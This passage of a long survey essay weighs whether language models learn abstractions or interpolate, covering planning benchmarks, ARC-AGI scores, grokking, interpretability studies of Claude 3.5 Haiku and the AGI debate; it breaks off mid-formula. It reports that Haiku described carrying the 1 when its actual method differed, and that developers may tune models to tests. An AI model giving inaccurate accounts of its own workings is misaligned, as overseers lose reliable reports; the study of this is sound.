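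*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports results on 600 problems with three to five blocks. Among models without special training in reasoning, the best, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the problems with the usual names, but none reached 5% on the renamed version. Even when the prompt explained how to translate the new names back, GPT-4 solved only about 10%. This is among the best evidence that models of that generation depended on familiar wording.

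On the same tests, however, o1-preview solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems, 52.8% of the renamed ones, and 37.3% when the new names were random strings. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) found a similar drop on delivery problems, from 94% to 52%. On Blocks World problems that needed at least 20 moves, o1-preview solved 23.63%, even with the ordinary names. Still, Valmeekam and colleagues now described earlier models as approximate retrievers and o1 as an approximate reasoner. They also objected to its cost, which was $42.12 for 100 problems, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. A free planning program solved every problem in about a quarter of a second. These differences in cost and speed are a good reason to use the planning program, but they don't show that o1 was retrieving its answers.

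Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, ran a much harder version of the test and have since added newer models. They generated 360 new problems in eight domains, including Blocks World problems with up to 477 blocks, and checked every plan with a separate program. The language models could not use tools. They were compared with Scorpion Maidu, a planning program that won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition.

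| System | Solved with ordinary names (of 360) | Solved with random strings (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

Every language model that solved any problems did worse without meaningful names, so wording still helps. But the strongest model's performance did not collapse, contrary to what Kambhampati's account predicts.

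Gemini's total fell by the same amount in the domains it recognized under their new names as in the ones it did not. Corrêa and colleagues read the model's reasoning, which Google makes available to users, and found that it identified four of the eight domains from their structure. Its total fell from 104 to 97 in those four and from 141 to 134 in the others. If recognizing the old problems explained the result, the model should have held up better in the domains it identified.

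Current models differ, though. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% without help on four sets of planning problems, one of them a renamed Blocks World. GPT-5.4 did much worse on its own than with the planning system the researchers built around it.

### The ARC puzzles

Chollet designed his own test, ARC-AGI-1, so that familiarity would not help. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles use only basic notions such as objects and simple geometry, and people need about 30 seconds for each. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format, but its puzzles need several steps of reasoning and take people about five minutes.

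For years the results supported him. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, reports that the winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of ARC-AGI-1 by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models' scores on that benchmark rose little as the models grew. Chollet and colleagues reported in May 2025 that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2. By the end of that year, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% at $2.20 a puzzle, and the company Poetiq had reached 54% at $30 a puzzle by having Gemini 3 Pro revise its solutions repeatedly. In September 2026 OpenAI listed a score of 95.0% for GPT-6 Astra in the results it published with the model.

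Chollet and his colleagues had changed their account before that last result. *ARC-AGI-3* still says that base models, which answer without a reasoning stage, are limited to "memorization and interpolative retrieval", and that they were still doing poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. But it says that reasoning models, beginning with o1 and o3, have some "fluid intelligence", the ability to handle problems they were not prepared for. This is a large concession, because the textbook had called the inability to adapt to novelty inherent in fitting curves to data, and reasoning models are still networks fitted in that way.

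The revised claim is that reasoning models work only where the base model covers the subject well and answers could be checked exactly during training. The paper says that human reasoning, by contrast, is not limited by domain knowledge. That seems too strong, since people also reason better about subjects they know.

The Foundation also questions what high scores on the first two tests mean. A developer can have a model invent puzzles in the ARC style, solve them and check the solutions, then train it on the successful reasoning. Repeating this millions of times could cover the range of possible puzzles so densely that new ones require little adaptation. As evidence, the Foundation points to Gemini 3 Deep Think, which received ARC puzzles as grids of numbers. The prompt did not mention the test or any colours, yet in its reasoning the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, as ARC does. The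 model had clearly learned from ARC material, but this example does not show whether it had also trained on millions of similar puzzles.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is meant to close this gap. It consists of small games on a 64-by-64 grid. The games come without instructions, so the player must learn the controls and the goal by acting. To keep the games different, the designers compared the programs that would solve them. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. The designers also checked that a million random moves would not get past any level after the first.

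Another sceptical view comes from the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik and her colleagues, who regard language models as cultural technologies, like writing or libraries, that pass on what people have found out. Her co-author Henry Farrell explains the reasoning in *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?* Children discover new causal relationships by trying things out, whereas language models learn from text that people wrote after doing so. The models should therefore be bad at working out the structure of an unfamiliar world from the data it gives them. The ARC-AGI-3 games are relevant to this view because they pose a small version of that problem.

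In the spring of 2026, people could solve all the games, while the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July. In September the Foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, each with a different harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's model and so gives the fairer comparison. It scored 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long session. The higher score suggests that much of Astra's shortfall with the Standard harness came from trouble keeping track of a long game, and less of it from an inability to work out the rules. The Foundation does not claim that Astra has reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly the ability to learn and do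 whatever people can.

Trial and error inside the game lowers a system's score, because the score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people. A sceptic may still say that such systems search for something that works, since reasoning steps between moves don't count as actions and a model can use them to compare many plans. But to compare them usefully, it has to predict what each move would do, which requires some grasp of the rules of a game it has just met.

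A better objection is that Astra may have trained on similar games. The designers made their games unlike existing ones and unlike each other, but they could not control what developers would build after the release. Chollet could also object that his 2019 definition of intelligence takes into account all the experience behind a skill, whereas the ARC-AGI-3 score counts only actions within the game. Astra could match people on that score and still be far less intelligent by his definition, because it needed vastly more training than any person. But this objection concerns how efficiently Astra learns, and a system that learns inefficiently can still acquire real abstractions.

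Astra's score counts against the broad version of Gopnik's view, that language models cannot discover the structure of an unfamiliar environment. It does not rule out a narrower version about the physical world, because these games are tiny and follow exact rules, while the physical world is large and messy.

Some critics of the tests are not defending language models. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that ARC may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. That possibility makes ARC scores weaker evidence, whether low scores are used against the models or high scores in their favor.

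### New mathematics and Zenil's test

Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) describes how Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur, used ChatGPT to solve Erdős Problem #1196. The problem is about 60 years old and concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. ChatGPT supplied the main idea, and mathematicians verified it. ChatGPT could not have copied the answer, because nobody had solved the problem before. According to the magazine, language models had solved many other problems that had been open for decades.

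Such results rule out the simplest version of retrieval, unless someone overlooked an old proof. They are harder to weigh against Chollet's version, because a new proof may combine known techniques. But most proofs by human mathematicians do that too, and people don't usually conclude that the mathematician failed to understand the problem. If interpolation includes finding the combination of known ideas that solves a problem after decades of failure, then much of what people call reasoning is also interpolation.

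In the same article, Hector Zenil of King's College London instead says that the systems behind these proofs are no longer language models alone, because developers have connected them to symbolic software, which follows explicit rules of logic. This may be true of some of the systems, but it cannot explain the planning results of Corrêa and colleagues, who gave the models no tools.

Zenil and his team built a test that does not use human abilities as its standard. Systems must find the regularities in data, predict how short sequences continue, and work out what could have produced the data. The test is based on the idea of compression. For example, the list 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 can be replaced by a short rule, the squares in order, which also gives the next number. Zenil regards science as this kind of compression, and the idea resembles Freeborn's criterion for a real regularity.

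Zenil's team tested leading models for superintelligence, which Zenil defines as flawless abstraction and prediction. The models did poorly, and newer versions did worse than their predecessors. Zenil concludes that developers are tuning models to look intelligent on tests made for people. The decline is evidence against the view that each new model understands more than the last. But the team published its results before GPT-6 Astra came out, and no person meets Zenil's standard either.

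Zenil's own conclusion is mixed. He says believers in deep learning were "more right" than he had thought, and that language models compress a model of the world and can do some very basic abstract reasoning.

### Marcus on behaviour and mechanism

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that success on tests is the wrong kind of evidence. The paper expands their reply in *Nature* to a 2026 comment there claiming that AGI had already arrived. They accept that language models have solved some open problems in mathematics, but object that developers train on the tests or on close imitations of them, and that models then falter in real settings that differ only slightly.

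Some of the evidence offered for interpolation is economic, such as the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI automation would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. This has little bearing on what models learn, because the figure is a forecast and firms can be slow to adopt a technology for reasons unrelated to whether it understands anything.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. They often reached the same final rating, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgement, while the models gave confident ratings anyway. Quattrociocchi and colleagues call this replacement of judgement by plausible text "epistemia". The difference is real, and worrying for anybody who relies on the ratings. But it may have more to do with how developers train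 models to respond than with whether the models have abstractions, since people who understand a subject well can also be overconfident.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues base their best argument on a 1964 study in which pigeons learned to tell photographs with people in them from photographs without, then sorted photographs they had never seen. They point out that this does not show that the birds reason flexibly about people, because very different processes can produce the same behaviour.

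GPT-4's failures on the renamed planning problems showed that it depended on familiar words, but they did not show that it had no method for planning.

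## The case that language models learn abstractions

Researchers can find out what method a model uses by looking inside the network or by tracing its answers back to its training data. Studies of both kinds have found rules and procedures that models apply to new cases. People who think language models learn abstractions also argue more generally that a network of limited size could not predict text so well just by storing it.

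### Why a lookup table would not fit

Pairs of ten-digit numbers make about 8 × 10¹⁹ different addition problems. Each answer takes about 34 bits to store, so a table of all the answers would need nearly 3 × 10²¹ bits. A network with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each holds 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. The table is about 170 million times too big for it, but the rule for addition is no longer for ten-digit numbers than for three-digit ones. If a network reliably adds ten-digit numbers, it can't be looking up the answers.

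The number of possible programs grows just as quickly with length. If a programmer had only 20 sensible choices for each line, there would be about 10 trillion ten-line programs and about 10²⁶ twenty-line programs. Even the training text is too big for a model to store. Olmo 3's training data contain about 180 tokens for each parameter of its largest version, so at 16 bits per parameter, the network has less than a tenth of a bit for each token. It can store some passages verbatim, but it can predict the rest well only by storing what many texts have in common.

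This argument rules out a complete lookup table, but it does not show that the network has found the right rule. Adding each column of digits without carrying is a shorter rule than real addition, and it gives the right answer for about one in six pairs of numbers from 0 to 999. A network could learn a collection of such shortcuts and still predict far better than chance. Chollet could accept the whole argument, since the vector programs he describes are compressed too.

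### Grokking

The clearest demonstration that a network can find an exact rule comes from tiny networks. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the type of network behind large language models, to fill in tables of arithmetic modulo 97, where numbers wrap around at 97 as hours do at 12, so 90 + 10 = 3. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the input didn't show that 4 comes after 3. The network had about 400,000 parameters, plenty of room to memorize the 97 × 97 = 9,409 entries in a full table.

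Power and colleagues trained a network on half the entries in a division table. Within 1,000 training steps, it got almost all of those entries right, but its accuracy on the other half was about chance and hardly changed for 100,000 steps. After nearly a million steps, the network was close to perfect on the entries it had never seen. They named this late jump grokking.

The network had room to memorize the whole table, so a lack of space cannot explain the jump. Weight decay explains part of it. This common training technique shrinks every parameter slightly at each step and so favours solutions that work with small parameters. In one set of tests, adding it more than halved the amount of data the network needed, compared with most other adjustments, but the division network generalized without it. The networks did not learn every rule that has a short formula. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97,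 they only memorized their training examples, even when Power and colleagues trained them on 95% of the table.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one of these networks had learned. They trained a transformer with a single layer on 30% of the 12,769 sums modulo 113, until it got nearly all the others right as well. It had learned to add by rotating around a circle:

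1. The network turns each number a into an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. Counting from 0 to 113 then goes around the circle exactly k times. The network represents the angle by its cosine and sine.
2. It combines the angles of a and b into the angle of their sum:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

   The wrapping around at 113 takes care of itself, because 113 steps lead back to the starting point.
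3. For each possible answer c, it computes

   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc),

   which equals 1 for the right answer and is smaller for every other.
4. It adds up these scores for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and gives the answer with the highest total.

For example, 100 + 50 is 37 modulo 113. With k = 14 alone, 37 would score 1 and the wrong answer 45 would score 0.998. If all five values of k count equally, 37 scores 5 and 45 scores about 1.4.

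Nobody programmed this method into the network, and few people would think of adding that way. To check that the network used it, Nanda and colleagues removed the parts of its output that corresponded to the five values of k, and its performance fell to chance. When they instead removed everything except those parts, the network performed slightly better than it had with its output intact.

They also followed the method as it developed. In the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network memorized answers. Over the next 8,000, the circular method took shape, but performance on unseen sums stayed poor. Accuracy jumped only after this, when weight decay removed the memorized answers. For thousands of passes, the network had a general method that its test score did not reflect. This is a small, fully worked example of what Queloz and Beckmann describe, a sound procedure that other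 mechanisms outweigh.

The evidence for abstraction is the method Nanda and colleagues recovered, which works for every pair of numbers in the table. The late jump itself is not a sign of insight. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, produced it in much simpler statistical models, including linear regression. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced it on images and language and removed it on arithmetic. Nanda and colleagues saw no delay when they used enough training data.

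Researchers need the right tools to recover a network's method. Those who studied multiplication modulo a prime had found a cluttered pattern inside their networks and took it for a different, less orderly method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the clutter to the use of a mathematical tool suited to addition. Modulo a prime, every number except 0 is a power of one suitable base, so the network can multiply numbers by adding their exponents, and it does. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. But networks do not always learn the same method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which different training settings produced quite different methods for the same sums.

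A sceptic can point out that these networks only filled gaps in a closed table. They had been trained on every number in it many times, and could not handle a number outside it, such as 114. Grokking shows that training by small corrections can turn a memorizing transformer into one that follows an exact rule, but it doesn't show whether this happens in a language model trained on trillions of words of messy text.

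### Inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) looked for such mechanisms in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model released in October 2024. The individual units of a network usually take part in many unrelated tasks, so the researchers built an approximate copy of the model with 30 million replacement units, called features. These more often correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas or a rhyme. The researchers traced which features activated which others for a given prompt, then checked their findings by intervening on the real model.

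When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas and then answered Austin. After the researchers replaced those features with ones for California, the model answered Sacramento. It had therefore used the intermediate step of identifying the state, although the researchers also found a parallel shortcut that skipped this step.

The model added 36 and 59 using two calculations at once. One estimated the sum at around 92. The other found the last digit from a memorized table of one-digit sums, in which 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the standard school method of carrying the 1, so a model's account of its own method is evidently poor evidence of the method it used.

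A sceptic could fairly say that this combination of a heuristic and a lookup table isn't the rule for addition, but the model used the same parts in texts that never mention adding. The feature for 6 plus 9 was active in a table of astronomical measurements. Earlier observations in the table had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, and the model predicted that one begun at minute 6 would end at minute 45. The feature was active again in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to supply the year. The journal began in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. Recombining similar passages wouldn't obviously explain why the same component handles both a citation and a sum.

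The researchers found that the model sometimes plans a rhyme before it writes the line. They had expected it to write word by word and find a rhyme at the end. When they gave it the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", it ended the second with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit". In 25 randomly chosen poems, they activated features for a word they had picked, and the model ended the line with that word 70% of the time. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tools missed some or because the model does not always plan.

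Concepts shared between languages are harder to explain as recombined text, because texts in different languages have few or no words in common. The researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of 27 features in the groups they identified as multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts. They then replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, and the model responded with a synonym in the language of the prompt. Features were also shared between languages more often in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, most noticeably between English and Chinese. However, the shared features were linked more directly to English words than to words in the other languages.

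Lindsey and colleagues report that they got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published cases that had worked. Even in those, they explained only a small fraction of what the model did. Their copy of the model is imperfect and leaves out the attention mechanism, which moves information between words. Some interventions worked only at unnatural strengths. The synonym features, for example, had to be six times as active as normal. The results show that these mechanisms exist, but not how much of the model's behavior they explain. Claude 3.5 Haiku is also two years old, and current models may rely on rules and shortcuts in different proportions.

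### Tracing answers to training documents

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, approached the question from the training data. They asked which documents had made a model's answer more likely. The exact way to find out would be to retrain the model without each document in turn, which nobody could afford, so they estimated the effect with a formula:

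influence of x on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ).

Here θ is the model's parameters, L(x, θ) is its prediction loss on document x, and f measures how probable the model makes the answer. The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which the loss on x rises fastest, so training on x moves the parameters the opposite way. The matrix H adjusts for how sharply the overall training loss curves around the current parameters, and ∇f converts the shift in parameters into a change in the answer's probability.

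They applied this to two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and ranked 5 million training documents for each question. Half the questions were about facts, such as the height of the tallest mountain. The others needed a few steps of mathematics, such as finding the slope of a line through two points.

The 500 most influential documents contained the answers to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For the mathematical questions, the researchers found the answer there twice for the smaller model and never for the larger. The full set of 5 million documents did contain answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but the documents with those answers were not among the most influential.

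The most influential documents for slope questions often explained how to calculate a slope, in mathematics or in code. One was a JavaScript function that divides the difference in y by the difference in x. With the larger model, documents of this kind ranked in the top 100 for all 20 slope questions. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others that used different numbers. The researchers tested whether similar wording explained this by trying similarly worded questions that needed no reasoning, and the pattern mostly disappeared.

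Ruis and colleagues note that their 5 million documents were a small sample of the training data, so the models might have relied on rare documents outside the sample that contained the answers. They think this unlikely, partly because simple arithmetic on small numbers is so common. They also left out the later stage of training, in which the models learned to follow instructions. They don't claim that models never retrieve answers or that models' reasoning is robust.

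The study is good evidence that these models did not look up answers to the mathematical questions. It is weaker evidence against Chollet's view, because a slope formula with four empty slots could be one of the vector programs he describes. Whether models can build new procedures when no stored one fits is still in dispute, and simple slope questions can't test it.

### The claim that general intelligence has already arrived

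In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, Bubeck and his colleagues drew a much broader conclusion from what GPT-4 could do, arguing that it could reasonably count as an early and incomplete form of AGI. Because GPT-4 might have seen standard tests in training, they made up unusual tasks, such as drawing a unicorn in a programming language meant for technical diagrams and mapping the rooms of a text game it had explored. They saw its success across many fields as a sign of general ability, but acknowledged that they had not explained how GPT-4 achieved it. They also thought that producing one word at a time made it poor at planning ahead. The rhyming experiment suggests that a model working this way can do some planning, at least over a single line.

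Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks went further in a comment in *Nature* in February 2026, arguing that current language models already have general intelligence. By this they mean enough breadth across fields and enough depth within them, by human standards. Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes three levels of evidence they use. The lowest is ordinary conversation, and in one experiment people took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time. The next is expert performance, such as gold medals at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. Chen and his co-authors hold that the leading models meet the first two levels, and that requiring the third would hold machines to a higher standard than people.

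Their standard is reasonable for general ability, but it doesn't show what the models have learned. They hold, for example, that a system has a world model if it can predict what would happen under different circumstances. A system could do that without any internal representation of the situation.

Marcus and his co-authors replied, using the example of the pigeons, that behaviour alone cannot identify the process behind it. Chen and colleagues had already answered this kind of objection. In a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they say that when judging other people, "we do not attempt to peer inside their heads to verify understanding". People infer understanding from conversation and problem solving, and Chen and colleagues see no reason to treat machines differently.

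The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on the Daily Nous article, argues that a big enough lookup table could produce any conversation, yet nobody would call it intelligent. He adds that when people judge each other, part of their evidence is knowing that the other person has a human brain and isn't secretly using a phone. They have no such evidence when they judge a machine. Maudlin is right that behaviour alone doesn't prove intelligence in principle, but his table would be larger than the universe, as he acknowledges. He replies that language models show that an unintelligent system can produce such conversations at a practical size, but this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

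Another objection is that developers build language models to pass for intelligent. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, calls it circular to use the same tests to build a system and to evaluate it. This is a serious problem for tests of conversation, where a model can succeed by sounding human, but less so for programs and proofs, which have to work. Salvaggio accepts this for code, where he finds it hard to distinguish a machine that behaves as if it can code from one that can.

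*AI and the human mind* (Vannacci, 2026), another reply in *Nature*, argues that people and language models are not equally mysterious. Nobody fully understands how human minds work, whereas engineers built language models to predict tokens, and Vannacci thinks this known mechanism is enough to explain their behaviour without any appeal to understanding. But knowing what a network has learned to predict doesn't tell us how it makes its predictions. Nanda and colleagues knew everything about how their network had been built and trained, and they still had to analyse its internal workings to discover that it added numbers by rotating around a circle.

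## Views on which understanding comes in kinds and degrees

Trained networks can contain exact rules, memorized tables and rough shortcuts, sometimes side by side, so the choice between understanding and interpolation may be a false one. The philosophers Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz argue for this view in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), and would rather ask which connections a model has learned and how it uses them.

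### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz start from Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that one kind of understanding consists in "seeing connections". They distinguish three kinds of understanding, each building on the one before.

Conceptual understanding connects the different ways the same thing can appear. A text may name the Golden Gate Bridge, call it "the coloured bridge in SF" or describe it in Chinese. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active in all such cases, and also when the model received a picture of the bridge. They checked that the feature reached its highest values only for this bridge, not for bridges or landmarks in general. When they amplified it, the model answered "The Golden Gate Bridge itself" to a question about the highest-calorie food at McDonald's.

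The researchers found this feature by training a second network to represent the model's activations using only a few active units at a time. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that such units sometimes reflect statistical artifacts rather than anything the model uses. But amplifying this feature turned every conversation towards one bridge, which an artifact would be unlikely to do.

State-of-the-world understanding concerns facts that could have been otherwise. The concept of the bridge doesn't include its location in San Francisco, so a model has to learn that separately. It can store the fact in its parameters as a strong connection from the bridge feature to a feature for being in San Francisco. Fixed connections are not enough for facts that change. The evidence that a model can track such facts comes from Othello-GPT, the small network trained only on lists of moves. Researchers used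 probes to read from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was empty, held a disc of the player about to move, or held an opponent's disc. When they edited the activations for a square, the network's moves changed to fit the altered board.

Principled understanding, as Beckmann and Queloz use the term, means finding a compact rule behind many separate facts. Their example is the network that learned to add by rotating around a circle. Their standard is fairly strict and excludes the induction head, a mechanism that completes repeated sequences. Suppose a text has mentioned Michael Jordan and the word "Michael" appears again. One part of the model has already marked "Jordan" as the word that came after "Michael", and another part looks for a word with that mark and copies it. This works equally well for random strings, so it is a general procedure and not a stored fact about Jordan.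 Beckmann and Queloz exclude it because it doesn't reveal anything that connects one fact with another.

The evidence is weaker for higher degrees of understanding. Claude 3 Sonnet was a commercial language model, but researchers trained Othello-GPT and the addition network on a single narrow task each. Beckmann and Queloz also cite mechanisms in ordinary language models, such as one for comparing two numbers, but none of these is as complete as the circular method for addition. The findings refute the view that a language model only counts which words tend to follow which, but they don't refute Chollet's view, since the vector programs he describes are more than word counts.

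### Several mechanisms at once

Beckmann and Queloz think that language models differ most from people in running several different mechanisms in parallel. When Claude 3.5 completes the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the words "plays" and "sport" make both basketball and football more likely. Separately, the name "Michael Jordan" favours basketball and suppresses the alternatives. The model adds the two effects to get its answer. Even Othello-GPT's representation of the board seems to be made up of many local rules.

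They also give the circular method as an example, since it adds up results for five values of k. This example is less convincing because all five calculations use the same formula.

In research that Beckmann and Queloz cite, one part of a model followed the logical form of an argument, but other parts, which responded to how plausible the argument's statements were, could outweigh it. The model was more likely to accept a valid argument about apples and fruit than an equally valid one whose premises made apples a kind of institution. Psychologists have found the same bias in people, so this bias alone is weak evidence that a model has no grasp of logic.

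Some researchers, including the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, have suggested that relying on a large collection of heuristics counts against understanding. Scientists usually think they understand something better when fewer principles explain it. Beckmann and Queloz reply that people need simple principles because they can keep only a few things in mind, whereas a network can run thousands of heuristics at once.

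This answers only part of the objection, because a short rule not only saves memory but also covers new cases, while a heuristic may work only near the cases that produced it. Beckmann and Queloz mention researchers who argue that messy mechanisms limit generalization. If so, a collection of heuristics could match a rule on familiar problems but do worse on unfamiliar ones.

### Mitchell on testing an alien intelligence

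Krakauer's co-author Mitchell, of the Santa Fe Institute, considers language models an alien kind of intelligence, as Beckmann and Queloz do, but she is more doubtful about what the models have learned. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, her account of a keynote at NeurIPS 2025, she recommends testing them the way psychologists test babies and animals. Those psychologists cannot assume that their subjects reach a right answer the way an adult would.

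Her cautionary example is Clever Hans, a German horse that answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. A 1904 study concluded that his abilities were genuine because he could perform without his trainer. In 1907 the psychologist Oscar Pfungst showed that Hans failed if the questioner did not know the answer or if Hans could not see the questioner's face. Hans had been reading people's expressions to tell when to stop tapping.

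Mitchell has run similar controls on language models. If the string abc changes to abd, most people will change pqrs to pqrt. GPT-3 had matched or beaten people on most tests in a set of analogy tests that included such puzzles. Mitchell and Martha Lewis then reordered some letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols, and told the solver the new order. People did about as well as before, while GPT-3 and later GPT models did substantially worse. Those models are now old, but the test shows why the original score was weak evidence.

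Her group also gave OpenAI's o3 and models from the Claude and Gemini families a simplified version of the ARC puzzles, and asked for both the rule and the finished grid. When the grid was right, the models stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. In one puzzle about horizontal and vertical shapes, o3 gave a wrong rule that happened to produce the right grid. Gemini's rule relied on the sizes of the numbers representing colours.

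The comparison is not quite fair, because the models received numbers where people saw colours, so looking for a rule about numbers was reasonable. It is also unclear how closely the rules the models stated match the method they used. Mitchell notes that the stated rules nearly always fitted the grids the models produced, and treats them as a first approximation to the method. But Claude 3.5 Haiku's false account of carrying the 1 also fitted its answer.

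Low scores can mislead too. When the models were given the puzzles as pictures, they sometimes stated the right rule but failed to apply it, for instance because they misjudged the grid's size. Mitchell compares this with research on infants. Jean Piaget saw that babies under about nine months do not search for a hidden toy, and concluded that they do not know it still exists. Later psychologists suggested that the babies do know, but forget about the toy or cannot coordinate the movements needed to reach it. Psychologists call the underlying ability "competence" and the behavior seen in a test "performance".

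In a March 2026 interview, *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human* (Riley, 2026), Mitchell said that making sense of the world and dealing with novelty requires something like a world model, or a collection of them. She added, "I don't think large language models yet have that kind of capacity." She was agnostic about whether intelligence requires a body. In August, according to Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she argued that researchers still lack adequate ways to measure machine cognition.

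GPT-6 Astra's scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games, which came out in September, count against the judgement she made in March. By her own standards, though, someone should first vary the games to check what Astra relies on.

### Why a world model may not be enough

Mitchell and Andrew Ng disagree about whether language models have world models, but both treat world models as central to understanding. In *Beyond World Models*, Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi of the Indian Institute of Science argue that having a world model is not enough for understanding, so finding one inside an AI system would not show that the system understands. They do not deny that AI systems can understand things.

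One of their examples is a computer made of dominoes, which they take from Douglas Hofstadter. Each domino springs back up shortly after it falls, so chains of them can carry signals around loops and carry out a program. This one tests whether a number is prime:

1. To test 641, someone sets up 641 dominoes in a row that serves as the input, then tips over the first.
2. The falling dominoes set off other chains, which test whether 2, 3, 5 and so on divide the number.
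3. If one of them does, a signal runs down a row called the divisor stretch.
4. If none does, a signal runs down another row, the prime stretch.

When the number is 641, the divisor stretch stays standing. An observer with a perfect world model of the dominoes can correctly say that a particular domino in the stretch never fell because its neighbour never hit it, that the neighbour's neighbour never fell either, and so on back to the start. The better explanation is that 641 is prime. Primality also explains what happens with other numbers, since the domino will stay up for 643, which is prime, and fall at some point for 645, which is 5 × 129.

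An observer who could simulate every domino would also predict the right result for 643 and 645. So the example is about explanation, and a test of prediction alone cannot distinguish the two observers. *Beyond World Models* makes a similar point about mathematics, where someone can check every step of a proof without seeing why the steps come in that order.

A natural reply is to add "641 is prime" to the world model as a state. Gupta and Pruthi answer that if anything can be a state, no failure of understanding could count against the theory, because its defenders could always add another state. They call the reply circular because it puts into the states the very understanding that the states are supposed to explain.

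They are right about the theory in general, but the problem is less serious for claims about a particular network. Researchers could use probes and interventions to check whether the network represents primality and relies on it to predict the dominoes. Finding nothing would count against the claim that this network's world model includes primality. The example is also less of a problem for Beckmann and Queloz, because they already distinguish tracking the state of a board from grasping a principle behind many facts.

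### Defining a concept and using it

A person who can explain a concept can usually apply it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues argue that exams rely on this being true, and that it isn't true of language models. The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

Their argument begins with how people misunderstand things. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to expose the mistake. To make this exact, let f be an interpretation of a concept, which labels every relevant piece of text as valid or invalid, and let f* be the correct one. Let H be the set of interpretations that people might have. A set of questions S is a keystone if, for every f in H,

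f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S implies f = f*,

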